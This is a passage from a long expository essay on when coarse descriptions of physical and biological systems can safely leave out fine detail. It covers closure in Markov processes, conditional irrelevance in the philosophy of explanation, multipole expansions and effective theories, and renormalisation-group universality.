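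K is a sum of cosine waves, one for each oscillator. With a single oscillator, K never dies away, so the distant past always matters. If there are many oscillators with widely spread frequencies, their waves soon get out of step and cancel. In the limiting case that Chakraborty derives, K becomes an instantaneous spike, and the memory term turns into ordinary friction, which depends only on the present momentum. The coarse description then no longer depends on the past, though it still contains noise.

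Mori and Zwanzig's method produces the same kinds of terms for other systems and other coarse variables. It doesn't necessarily make the problem easier, since calculating K can require solving for the hidden detail. But it shows that a modeller can usually leave the history out if K decays much faster than the coarse variables change.

### Three bodies of similar mass

Three stars of equal mass at similar distances from one another can't be simplified this way. Suppose we treat stars A and B as one body, with their combined mass at the midpoint between them. Let A and B be a distance d apart, and let the pull between two stars at that distance be 1.

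If star C is also d from the midpoint, the one-body model predicts a pull of 2. The actual pull is 4.44 when all three stars are in line, and 1.43 when C is off to the side, equally far from A and B. The pair's orientation changes the pull by a factor of about three, and the one-body model doesn't include orientation. At ten times the distance, the model is within 1% of the correct pull in both arrangements.

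The third star also disrupts the pair. When the three are in line, C is half as far from its nearer neighbour as A and B are from each other, so it pulls on that neighbour four times as strongly as the other star in the pair does. C could even replace that other star. The same calculation applies whichever two stars the astronomer groups, so no two form a closed pair.

Closure depends on the masses as well as the distances. If C were a speck of dust, A and B would be a closed pair however close it came, because its pull would have a negligible effect on them, even though their pull would strongly affect the dust. Closure therefore requires only that nothing outside the unit disturb it in ways the model omits. The unit can still have large effects on its surroundings.

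Small errors also matter more here than in the Markov chains above, where they at worst add up. In many close encounters between three stars, a slight difference in starting positions grows exponentially, so errors in the forecast positions multiply from one moment to the next.

### Prediction, causation and computation

Rosas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of closure and prove how they are related. They start with causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the ε-machine (epsilon-machine), the simplest model that predicts the process as well as its past allows.

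A coarse process also has a second machine, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine). It also predicts the coarse future, but from the fine past, and it keeps only the fine distinctions that affect the prediction. If a and b both move to c with probability 0.1, each machine has two states, one for a and b together and one for c.

When the chances are 0.1 and 0.5, the υ-machine needs three states, because the difference between a and b now matters. Leaving out detail makes the best available predictor more complicated here, because the ε-machine needs infinitely many states. Each extra step spent in the group changes the forecast.

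The three kinds of closure are as follows:

- **Informational closure** means that the coarse past contains as much information about the coarse future as the fine past does.
- **Causal closure** means that the ε-machine and the υ-machine match, state for state. Every fine distinction that matters for the coarse future is then available at the coarse level.
- **Computational closure** means that a modeller can obtain the ε-machine of the coarse process by grouping the states of the fine one. The theory of the coarse level is then a simplified version of the theory below it.

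The first theorem is that informational and causal closure are equivalent, even though informational closure compares only amounts of information and causal closure compares whole machines. Each machine is the smallest one that predicts as well as its source allows. If the coarse past predicts as well as the fine past, both machines are the smallest solution to the same problem, so they must match.

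According to the second theorem, causal closure implies computational closure whenever the coarse state depends only on the present fine state. A four-state example shows that the reverse is false. States 1 and 3 always lead to 1 or 2, and states 2 and 4 always lead to 3 or 4, with equal chances in each case. A modeller groups 1 and 2 as A, and 3 and 4 as B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record of As and Bs looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. Its ε-machine has one state, and grouping all the fine states together gives that same state, so the record is computationally closed. But it is not causally closed, because the fine state determines the next letter with certainty and the past letters don't help predict it.

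No analysis of the coarse record alone could reveal this, because the record is perfectly memoryless and its statistics give no sign that anything is missing. To show that a description is closed, a researcher therefore needs some access to the fine level or a good theory of it.

The third theorem connects closure to lumpability. Even when a process has memory, its causal states form a Markov chain, so Kemeny and Snell's test applies to them. Under mild conditions, a grouping of causal states that passes the test gives an informationally closed description. If the grouped states are memoryless only for certain starting conditions, the description is computationally closed but may not be informationally closed. Computational closure is therefore more fragile than informational closure, and a small departure from the system's usual mix of states can destroy it.

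The theorem also lets researchers use existing algorithms for finding lumpable groups to look for closed descriptions. They would first have to estimate the causal states, which Rosas and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for large systems.

#### Counting molecules

One of their case studies is the Ehrenfest model, a simple picture of gas spreading between two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule chosen at random from n moves to the other chamber with probability q. The fine state lists the chamber of every molecule. The coarse state is z, the number of molecules in the first chamber, which falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, so the count is lumpable and closed in all three senses.

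With 100 molecules there are about 10³⁰ fine states but only 101 possible counts. Chakraborty's formula for the information in the two descriptions implies that, once the gas has settled, the count keeps about 4.4 of the 100 bits needed to specify the fine state. A simulation of the count alone is still exact, and choosing which molecules go where gives no extra control over future counts. The count is closed from the first step, even before the gas settles, because the molecules all behave alike.

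#### What the causal reading requires

Rosas and colleagues qualify their use of "causal". They build their machines from the probabilities of events, so the machines support conclusions about interventions only if the fine description includes everything relevant, or if intervening would leave those probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, causal closure means only that the coarse level predicts its own future as well as the available data allow.

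For example, a barometer's current reading might predict its later readings very well, since low readings tend to persist for hours. But if someone pushes the needle down, it springs back at once.

The equivalence of informational and causal closure is therefore a weaker result than it sounds. It holds partly because Rosas and colleagues define causes as distinctions that improve prediction. A separate test is needed to check whether interventions on chosen coarse variables have matching effects at the fine level.

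### Closed but useless

Some summaries are closed for uninteresting reasons. If a map assigns the number 1 to every fine state, its output is perfectly predictable, and knowing the fine state cannot improve the forecast. Pure noise is also closed. If one part of a system behaves like a series of independent coin tosses, neither its past nor anything else about the system helps predict its next value.

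Rosas and colleagues deal with these cases by comparing ε-machines. A constant and pure noise each have a single-state machine, so they count as trivial. The same comparison prevents double counting. If a system contains two exact copies of one process, each copy is closed, but they share an ε-machine and so count as one computation.

This removes the emptiest summaries but leaves others that are hardly more useful. Conserved quantities are always closed, since their present value is also their future value. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a ring of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among itself and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Each old value contributes to three new ones, so whether the whole ring has an odd or even number of 1s never changes. This summary is not trivial by their standard, because it contains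 one bit of information about how the ring started, but you can learn almost nothing from it about the pattern of cells.

The three stars also have closed summaries of this kind. If nothing outside disturbs them, their shared centre of mass moves at a constant velocity, however the stars move around it. An astronomer can use this to predict where the centre of mass will be in a thousand years, but not which star will be thrown out, so closure alone doesn't make a summary useful.

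### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

The molecules in the Ehrenfest model are interchangeable, and Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, turns this observation into a general result. Suppose there is a set of ways to rearrange a system's states, such as swapping molecules, that leave all the transition probabilities unchanged. If g is one of these rearrangements, then

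p(gx → gy) = p(x → y) for all states x and y.

Rosas proves that a Markov chain with this property has a closed coarse description, which groups together all the states that the rearrangements turn into one another. The description is closed because for every move from x into some group, there is an equally likely move from gx into the same group. The total chance of entering the group is therefore the same from x as from gx, which is Kemeny and Snell's condition. This also explains why tree shapes are exactly lumpable. The processes that Alves and colleagues study do not depend on which species is which, so swapping the species' names leaves every probability unchanged.

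A smaller set of rearrangements gives a finer closed description. If half the molecules are red and half are blue, and a modeller allows swaps only between molecules of the same colour, the coarse state consists of the red count and the blue count in the first chamber. Allowing all swaps leaves only the total count, which is closed relative to both the two separate counts and the full list of molecules. One symmetric system can therefore have a hierarchy of closed levels.

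These levels can save a lot of calculation. Rosas considers an observer with an unreliable reading of each molecule's position. With 40 molecules, updating the probability of every fine state once would take a supercomputer about 14 days. Updating the probabilities of the 41 possible counts, using only the total of the readings, would take a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The shortcut loses some information about the count that is in the separate readings but not in their total. A variable can thus have closed dynamics even though a summary of the measurements is not the best way to estimate it.

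Rosas also tested the idea on Hopfield networks, simple models of memory that settle into one of several stored patterns. The networks had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Summaries based on these symmetries, such as which letter the network resembled regardless of orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings with the same number of coarse states. This agrees with the theory, but random groupings are a weak baseline, and Rosas built the symmetries in by choosing which patterns to store.

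Rosas notes that symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. In Simon's building, for example, the middle cubicle of room A has two neighbours in its own room and each end cubicle has one, so swapping the middle cubicle with an end one would change how heat flows. The room averages are still closed, because only the total links from each cubicle to the other rooms have to match. Exact symmetry convincingly explains closure in a gas of identical molecules. It is a less convincing explanation for cells, neurons or people, which are never quite interchangeable and whose closed levels, if they have any, are likely to be approximate.

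## When lower-level detail stops mattering to an explanation

Ecologists study wildebeest migration without using quantum mechanics, and the discovery that matter is quantum hardly changed ecology. An explanation that leaves out most of the physics can look incomplete, because physical facts fix biological ones, in the sense that two herds of wildebeest can't differ biologically unless something physical also differs. In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) asks how physics can fix the facts of biology and still matter so little to biologists.

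Robertson argues that physical detail matters to ecology, but only through facts that ecologists already take into account, such as rainfall and evolutionary history. This doesn't make biology fully independent of physics, which would contradict the starting point. Ecologists do ignore quantum mechanics because nobody can solve its equations for an animal, but that doesn't explain why ecology succeeds without those equations. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the things ecologists couldn't calculate were also the things they could safely ignore.

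### Conditional irrelevance

Robertson builds on a definition from Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*. Let E be what we want to explain, X the coarse variables and Y the fine ones. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

1. some intervention on X changes E;
2. some intervention on Y changes E; and
3. once an intervention has fixed X, no further change to Y that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

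For example, whether the water in a kettle boils depends on how its molecules move. But if the water is at 100°C and ordinary pressure, it makes no difference which molecules are moving fast. To allow for chance, Robertson states the third condition in terms of probabilities. If A is the outcome, B the coarse fact and b the fine detail behind it, then

P(A | B and b) = P(A | B).

An explanation is autonomous, in this sense, to the extent that conditions like these hold for the detail it omits.

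Condition 2 rules out details that are irrelevant whatever else we hold fixed. For example, a spare football left at home has no effect on the path of a ball someone kicks in the park. The molecules in the kicked ball can affect its path, because moving enough of them would move the ball. They become irrelevant only once we know the position and velocity of the ball's centre of mass.

Conditional irrelevance is also compatible with reduction, the derivation of a coarse theory from a finer one. Physicists can derive many facts about temperature from the motion of molecules, and the derivation shows which features of the motion make no difference. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* gives a more extreme example. If every psychological property were identical to some neural property, psychology would reduce completely to neuroscience. Psychologists would then need nothing further from neuroscientists,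 because psychological theory would already contain all the relevant distinctions.

A coarse description can satisfy closure, the subject of the previous section, without satisfying conditional irrelevance, and vice versa. Closure is about whether the description's current state is enough to predict its later states. Conditional irrelevance is about what would happen under interventions, and it can apply to any outcome.

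### Flowing water and heated gas

For an ordinary liquid that barely compresses, the Navier–Stokes equation relates the velocity v to the pressure p:

ρ(∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v) = −∇p + μ∇²v.

The left side is the mass of a small volume of liquid times its acceleration, and the right side adds up the push from differences in pressure and the drag from neighbouring liquid. The molecules enter only through two numbers, the density ρ and the viscosity μ. In slow, steady flow through a narrow pipe of radius r and length L, with a pressure difference Δp between its ends, the volume that passes each second is

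Q = πr⁴Δp/(8μL).

If the pipe is a metre long and 2 mm wide, and the pressure difference is 1,000 pascals, water at 20°C flows at about 0.39 millilitres per second. Any other liquid of this kind with the same viscosity would flow at the same rate, whatever its molecules were like. At 50°C the water's viscosity is just over half its value at 20°C, so the flow rises to about 0.72 millilitres per second. The equation explains why less viscous water flows faster, but a physicist has to go back to the molecules to explain why warming water makes it less viscous.

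Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff on a simple computer model that reproduces realistic flow while leaving out most of the molecular detail. If such details generally mattered, they wrote, engineers would have to model the quarks in a bulldozer. They called that imaginary situation "model chaos" and said it doesn't occur because the scales of quarks and bulldozers are so far apart.

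Lower-level detail does matter for a gas's heat capacity, the heat it absorbs per degree of warming. A mole of nitrogen or of chlorine in a 25-litre vessel at 300 kelvin exerts a pressure of about one atmosphere, and pV = nRT predicts both pressures to within a percent or two. But warming the chlorine by one degree takes about 23% more heat than warming the nitrogen. Temperature, pressure and volume are almost the same for the two gases, so they can't explain the difference.

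Classical physics can't explain it either. In classical theory, each way in which a molecule can store energy adds R/2 to the heat capacity per mole, where R is the gas constant. A molecule of two atoms has three such ways from travelling, two from rotating and two from vibrating, so both gases should have a heat capacity of 3.5R at every temperature. In quantum theory, a molecule can take up vibrational energy only in steps. If θ is the size of a step, expressed as a temperature, and x = θ/T, the heat capacity at these temperatures is approximately

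C = 2.5R + R x²eˣ/(eˣ − 1)².

| Gas | Temperature (K) | θ (K) | Contribution from vibration | Heat capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 300 | 3,370 | 0.002R | 2.50R |
| Nitrogen | 1,000 | 3,370 | 0.42R | 2.92R |
| Nitrogen | 3,000 | 3,370 | 0.90R | 3.40R |
| Chlorine | 300 | 805 | 0.57R | 3.07R |

At room temperature, collisions are almost never energetic enough to set a nitrogen molecule vibrating. Chlorine has heavier atoms and a weaker bond, so its vibrational energy levels are closer together and many of its molecules vibrate.

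The coarse equation for flowing water was correct and needed only two numbers from outside, whereas physicists had to change the equation itself for the heated gas. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* uses this contrast to show that autonomy comes in degrees. Whether lower-level detail matters also depends on what is being explained, since the classical account of a dilute gas still works well for its pressure. As Robertson notes, physicists can derive the gas law from either classical or quantum assumptions, which is why the pioneers of thermodynamics could succeed without knowing that matter is quantum.

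Even the heat capacity depends on only some of the molecular detail. The spacing of the molecules' energy levels matters, but at a given temperature it makes practically no difference which molecules are vibrating at the moment. Once we know θ, which expresses that spacing as a temperature, we can ignore nearly all the remaining detail.

### How far autonomy extends

Robertson holds that individual facts, rather than whole sciences, are autonomous from lower-level detail. Evolutionary biology doesn't need quantum mechanics to explain why European robins migrate. But Robertson thinks an explanation of how they navigate does need it, because the proposed mechanism depends on quantum effects in molecules.

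An explanation can also be missing information from a larger scale. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* points out that the stiffness of the surrounding tissue affects how a tumour grows, so a theory of cancer that mentions only genes is incomplete. Woodward expects that neurobiological facts will often matter to psychology even after psychologists have accounted for all their own variables. In such cases, the best explanation would mix levels.

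Conditional irrelevance can have exceptions too. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. One pattern, called a glider, travels diagonally at a steady speed. Someone who knows where a glider is can usually predict where it will be later, whatever the rest of the grid looks like. But a glider may break up if it hits a stray group of live cells. Robertson would deal with such exceptions by adding background conditions, such as a clear path ahead. This works well if the conditions are simple to state, but listing them cell by cell would bring back most of the detail the coarse explanation was meant to leave out.

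### The argument for leaving detail out

The case for coarse explanation can be put in three steps:

1. To explain an outcome is to show what makes a difference to it.
2. Once the coarse variables are fixed, the fine detail makes no further difference.
3. An explanation that uses the coarse variables therefore loses nothing by leaving the fine detail out.

The first step is a view about explanation, and the second is a factual claim that scientists have to check case by case. Anyone who thinks that explaining an event means describing the process that produced it can accept the second step and still reject the conclusion.

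Woodward argues only that the coarse explanation is no worse than the fine one, even if somebody could produce the fine one. Brad Weslake had made the stronger claim that coarse explanations can be better because they also apply in physically impossible worlds. For instance, the gas law would still hold if molecules obeyed Newton's mechanics. Woodward replies that it would also hold if little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and that this adds nothing to our understanding of real gases.

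Usually nobody can give the fine-grained explanation. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. Superconductivity may have followed from that theory in principle, but physicists could not explain it until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer worked out what it depends on. Woodward therefore compares only explanations that someone can give. This is reasonable advice for working scientists, though it leaves open how the two kinds of explanation would compare if both were available.

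### Many arrangements, one coarse state

An older defence of coarse explanation relies on multiple realisability, the fact that different fine-level arrangements can produce the same coarse state. Hilary Putnam imagined a board with a square hole and a round hole, each one inch across, and a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side. The peg fits through the square hole but not the round one, because its faces measure about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Someone with enough computing power might deduce the same result from the positions of all the atoms. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it would hide the fact that any rigid peg and board of these sizes behave the same way.

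Jerry Fodor (1974) used multiple realisability to argue against reductivism, the view that all other sciences reduce to physics. He took reduction to require that each kind of thing in a higher-level science correspond to a kind in physics. But people can pay one another with shell beads, dollar bills or cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A law about payments would therefore have no single counterpart among the laws of physics, even though every payment is a physical event.

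Elliott Sober objected in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999) that the lower-level account still explains. His example is why smoking causes cancer. Different cigarettes may contain different carcinogens, but the chemicals in the smoke still do the damage. A smoker may not want to hear "the gory details", but Sober maintains that they are explanatory, so a very detailed account is at worst more explanation than the listener wanted.

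Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, replies that Sober is explaining single events, whereas Putnam and Fodor were concerned with general patterns. If one smoker's cancer came from a particular chemical, naming that chemical explains that case but not why smokers in general get cancer, since other smokers inhaled different chemicals. Removing the chemical from every cigarette would prevent only some of the cases, while stopping people from smoking would prevent all the cases that smoking causes. Ross seems right about this, but Sober's point about single events still holds. Sober could also explain the general pattern by listing all the carcinogens, though less concisely.

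Multiple realisability doesn't show that lower-level detail can be ignored. It requires only that some fine-level differences leave the coarse state unchanged, and those differences may still affect the outcome. In an example Robertson discusses, many mixtures of low-density and high-density cholesterol give the same total, so total cholesterol is multiply realisable. But low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol protects against it, so two people with the same total can have different risks. Conditional irrelevance therefore fails, and a doctor would not be justified in using only the total.

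### The pigeon that pecks at red

Some philosophers have tried to show that a coarse explanation can be better than a fine one. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and at nothing else. Someone shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. Saying that it pecked because the target was scarlet seems too specific, and saying that it pecked because the target was coloured seems too vague. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect if it passes two tests:

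- The effect would not have occurred if only some less specific version of the cause had been present.
- The effect would still have occurred if the cause had been present without any given more specific version of it.

Red passes both tests. The bird would not have pecked at a target of another colour, but it would still have pecked at one in a different shade of red. Scarlet therefore fails the first test, since the target didn't need to be scarlet.

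Woodward's earlier version, for cause variables with several values, required each change in the cause to go with a change in the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that this doesn't favour coarse causes, because a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan also meets the requirement. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, although both values are specific shades.

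Franklin-Hall argues that the obvious fix, requiring the cause variable to cover every possibility, overcorrects. Suppose the pigeon also pecks if someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its brain. The variable that covers the most possibilities would then contrast "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" with "none of these". Scientists don't explain things this way, and such an explanation gives very little information about what actually happened.

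Woodward accepts the scarlet–cyan example and replaces the old condition. His new condition is that when several explanations of the same effect are available, we should prefer the one that shows more fully what the effect depends on. The scarlet–cyan variable does badly because it leaves out what happens with all the other colours. The combined variable does badly because it leaves out how colour and tickling can act separately. An experimenter can change the colour of the target without tickling the pigeon, and a blindfold would block the effect of the colour but not that of the tickling. A model with separate variables for colour and tickling includes these facts.

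This answers both examples, but only by giving up part of what proportionality was supposed to do. A full list of shades, with a rule for which ones make the pigeon peck, shows everything that "red or not red" does. Woodward agrees that the new condition allows the coarse variable but doesn't require it. So Franklin-Hall's broader objection, that this approach can't show that coarse explanations are better, remains unanswered.

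### Proportionality or specificity

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion by measuring two properties of a cause. Both start from I, the amount by which setting the cause reduces our uncertainty about the effect. Specificity compares this with the total uncertainty about the effect, H(effect). Proportionality compares it with the uncertainty about the cause and effect together, H(cause, effect):

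specificity = I/H(effect), and proportionality = I/H(cause, effect).

Suppose an experimenter shows the pigeon four shades equally often, two of them red. Either the exact shade or just whether it is red is enough to determine whether the pigeon will peck, so both have a specificity of 1. The exact shade has a lower proportionality because it includes distinctions that make no difference to pecking.

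The two measures can also rank different causes highest. In one of Gebharter and Eronen's examples, four equally likely brain states lead to a mental state with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. A coarse variable groups the first two states and the last two together as separate pairs.

| Effect | Cause variable | Specificity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecking | Red or not red | 1 | 1 |
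| Pecking | Exact shade | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mental state | Two coarse states | 0.158 | 0.085 |
| Mental state | Four brain states | 0.195 | 0.069 |

The coarse variable is more proportional in the second example, but it tells us less about the effect. If a good explanation tells us how the effect would have differed under other conditions, we should judge explanations by their specificity. A coarse cause can be at most as specific as the fine states that determine it, and the two are equally specific when the fine detail is conditionally irrelevant. Gebharter and Eronen therefore support Woodward's claim that coarse explanations can be as good as fine ones, but they think proportionality does nothing to support it.

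Gebharter and Eronen doubt that exact equality is common in messy systems such as brains. They point out that it would fail if a mental state led to another with a probability of 0.7 when one brain state produced it and 0.69 when another did. They are right, but if the two brain states were equally likely, knowing which one was present would remove only about 0.01% of the uncertainty about what came next. Few psychologists would need that much accuracy, so approximate irrelevance is usually what matters in practice.

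### Whether more detail makes an explanation better

Carl Craver and David Kaplan have argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast we want to explain. For example, explaining why a neuron fired rather than staying silent may take less detail than explaining why it fired at one moment rather than a few milliseconds later. Critics have accused philosophers who explain things by describing mechanisms, such as Craver, of thinking that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this and accepts that scientists often have good practical reasons to omit details.

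Michael Strevens thinks irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse. On Strevens's account, we start with a causal model from which the event follows, then remove details or make them less precise as long as the event still follows. Suppose a rock weighing 7.3 kg breaks a window that any rock over 5 kg would have broken. We should then replace the exact weight with "over 5 kg". Strevens also requires that the remaining possibilities produce the event in causally similar ways, which would rule out combinations such as "red target or tickling".

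All of these philosophers could agree that the difference between 7.3 kg and 6 kg doesn't affect whether the window breaks. They disagree about whether mentioning the exact weight harms the explanation. That seems to depend on what else the explanation includes. "Any rock over 5 kg would have broken it" implies that a 7.3 kg rock would have, but the reverse is not true. Replacing the general statement with the exact weight therefore loses information, while adding the exact weight to it only makes the explanation longer.

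Extra detail sometimes helps. Franklin-Hall compares two explanations of why a car sped up. One mentions only that the driver pressed the accelerator, while the other also describes the parts of the engine. As long as the engine works normally, these details may add little to our understanding of why the car sped up at that moment. But we need them to work out what would happen if a part broke, because the connection between pedal and speed isn't enough for that. A mechanic who wants to know why the pedal has stopped working has to look inside the engine.

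## Why size and distance hide detail

Some details make little difference because they are small compared with the distances involved. Isaac Newton proved that a perfect sphere whose density depends only on depth pulls on everything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at its centre. An astronomer can therefore treat such a planet as a point, whatever its core is made of.

The real Earth bulges at the equator, so for the Earth this is an approximation. Above the equator, at a distance r from the Earth's centre, the pull on each kilogram is close to

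(GM/r²)[1 + (3/2)J₂(R/r)²].

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass, R is its radius at the equator (6,378 km), and J₂, about 0.00108, measures the bulge. The 1 in the brackets is the point-mass term, and the other term is the leading correction, which falls with the square of the distance. This correction is 1.4 parts in a thousand for a satellite 400 km up and about one part in two million at the distance of the Moon.

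A small correction can add up over time. Earth's equatorial bulge pulls a satellite slightly towards the equator, which slowly turns the plane of its orbit. For an orbit 400 km up and tilted at 51.6° to the equator, like that of the International Space Station, the plane turns by about a third of a degree per orbit, or 5° a day, and completes a full turn in 72 days. The point-mass model gives the pull at any moment to within a fraction of a percent, but it leaves out this turning, so it can't predict the orbit's orientation a month ahead.

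The same kind of expansion works for electric charges. Manohar (2018), in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories*, considers charges spread over a region of size a. At a distance r, their potential is that of a single point charge plus corrections of order a/r, (a/r)² and so on, usually multiplied by numbers not far from 1. If r is ten times a, a physicist who stops after the (a/r)² term should expect an error of roughly one part in a thousand. The first omitted term gives an estimate of the error, and including more terms improves the approximation. Manohar contrasts this with a simple quark model that describes certain particles to within about 25% but isn't the first term of any series, so nobody can systematically improve it.

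Physicists can use the expansion without knowing how the charges are arranged. *Nuclear forces from chiral effective field theory*, a 2010 primer, points out that the expansion is most useful when the arrangement is unknown, because its coefficients can be measured from outside. Geodesists measure J₂ this way, from satellite orbits.

### Removing detail one step at a time

With many interacting parts, it is harder to see which details fade. The renormalisation group is a method for working out how a description changes as a modeller removes fine detail step by step. The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets called spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbours tend to agree, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

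exp[K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)].

K is the strength of the link between neighbours relative to the temperature, so heating the chain lowers K. To remove every second spin:

1. Take the spin s₂, which lies between s₁ and s₃, and add up the contributions from its two possible values. The total is 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ.
2. Look for a direct link K′ between s₁ and s₃ that has the same effect. It would contribute AeᴷꞋ if they agree and Ae⁻ᴷꞋ if they differ, where A is a constant.
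3. Divide one case by the other. This gives e²ᴷꞋ = cosh 2K, which is equivalent to tanh K′ = (tanh K)².
4. Do the same along the whole chain. The remaining spins form another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a link of strength K′.

The procedure can then start again. If K is 1 at the beginning, the results are as follows.

| Steps | Distance between remaining neighbours | K | Chance that neighbours agree |
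|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.662 | 79% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.350 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.114 | 56% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 51% |

This step uses no approximation. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) notes that the shorter chain needs no new kinds of interaction, so the new K accounts for all the effects of the missing spins on the others. K shrinks towards zero from any finite starting value, and at zero the spins are independent of one another. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) concludes from this that the chain has no phase transition. The chain does not become magnetised as a whole at any temperature above absolute zero.

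### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

Magnets in two or three dimensions do have a phase transition. Below a critical temperature, most of their spins line up. Removing spins is also more complicated, because it creates new links between more distant spins and among groups of spins. The modeller then has to track many parameters.

*Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) describes a version of the procedure that the physicist Leo Kadanoff introduced. Physicists divide the grid into blocks of nine spins and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of the nine did. They then shrink the new grid to the old spacing and calculate the new parameters. Each round turns one model into another. A fixed point is a model that the procedure leaves unchanged.

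Near a fixed point, a parameter is *relevant* if a small departure from its fixed-point value grows with each round, and *irrelevant* if the departure shrinks. If each round doubles one departure and halves another, after ten rounds the first is about 1,000 times larger and the second about 1,000 times smaller. For a simple magnet near its critical temperature, the relevant parameters are the distance from that temperature and the strength of any outside magnetic field. Weak links between next-nearest neighbours are irrelevant in this sense. They can shift the critical temperature, but they don't change how the magnet behaves near it.

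Universality is the result that systems which differ only in irrelevant ways behave alike at large scales. Fluids provide a measured case. As a liquid and its vapour warm up together in a closed vessel, their densities approach each other and become equal at a critical temperature T꜀, which is 647 K for water and 304 K for carbon dioxide. Just below it,

difference in density ∝ [(T꜀ − T)/T꜀]^β.

The power β is called a critical exponent. In data from 1971 that Batterman cites, β was about 0.35 for both carbon dioxide, whose molecules have three atoms, and xenon, which consists of single atoms. In both fluids, halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the density difference by about 22%. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, each relative to its own critical values, and found that they fell on a single curve.

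The three-dimensional Ising model, a grid of spins with no molecules, had an estimated exponent of 0.315 in the same data. Later work put the exponent at about 0.326 for both the model and the fluids. Physicists now place superfluid helium in a different class because its ordered state has a different symmetry, although Batterman's table lists it in the same class, with an exponent of 0.359. The exponent β also depends on the number of dimensions, and is only 1/8 for the two-dimensional Ising model.

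### Effective theories and heavy particles

An effective theory covers a limited range of scales, and finer detail affects it only through a few constants. Manohar's example is the hydrogen atom. To calculate its main energy levels, a physicist can treat the proton as a heavy point with a charge of +1 and ignore the quarks inside it. Allowing for the proton's recoil changes the answer by about one part in 1,800. Calculating the hydrogen line that radio astronomers observe at 21 cm requires one more measured number, the strength of the proton's magnetism.

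The weak nuclear force shifts hydrogen's energy levels by only about 10⁻¹³ electronvolts, compared with the 13.6 electronvolts that bind the atom. But it is the main cause of a tiny difference between the atom's behaviour and that of its mirror image, so someone studying that difference can't leave the force out.

The weak force also shows how a heavy particle can turn into a constant. In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, the particles interact by exchanging a W boson of mass M. If p is the momentum exchanged and g is the strength with which the W interacts, the effect is proportional to

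g²/(M² − p²) = (g²/M²)(1 + p²/M² + …).

In units of energy, M is about 80 GeV and p is at most about 0.1 GeV, so the correction p²/M² is less than two parts in a million. Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of the weak force used a single constant in place of g²/M², and physicists calculated decays with it for decades before anyone had detected a W. Fermi's theory breaks down as p approaches M, because the corrections are no longer small.

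In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a general result of this kind, the decoupling theorem. According to *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* (2017), heavy particles that an experiment lacks the energy to produce can only change the values of the low-energy theory's constants or add interactions that shrink as the heavy mass grows. For example, the mass of the top quark affects the strength of electromagnetism at low energies. But *Effective Field Theories*, an earlier set of lectures, points out that a physicist who has measured that strength can ignore the top quark when studying hydrogen.

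The theorem applies only if the theory left after removing the heavy particle is renormalisable, meaning that physicists can absorb the infinities in its calculations into a finite number of constants. *TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) describes how the theorem fails when a heavy particle and some light ones all get their mass from the same source. Strengthening the source makes the light particles heavier too, so making only the heavy particle heavier means strengthening its interactions, which can cancel the effect of its greater mass. For example, physicists can drop the top quark from the theory of the strong force at low energies, but they cannot drop it so simply from the theory of the weak force, where it is the bottom quark's partner.

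Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, uses the renormalisation group to explain why renormalisable theories work so well at the energies physicists can reach. A non-renormalisable interaction has a coupling constant with the dimensions of length to a positive power D, and its effective strength at a length L falls roughly as L⁻ᴰ. If D = 2, the interaction is a million times weaker at lengths 1,000 times greater. A deeper theory could therefore contain many such interactions that experiments at larger scales would hardly detect.

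### Does universality need its own kind of explanation?

Batterman distinguishes the question of why carbon dioxide has the exponent it has from the question of why fluids with such different molecules share it. He argues that deriving the exponent for each fluid separately would not answer the second question, because the derivations wouldn't show that the differences between the fluids don't matter. The renormalisation group does show this, since it traces many different starting models to one fixed point.

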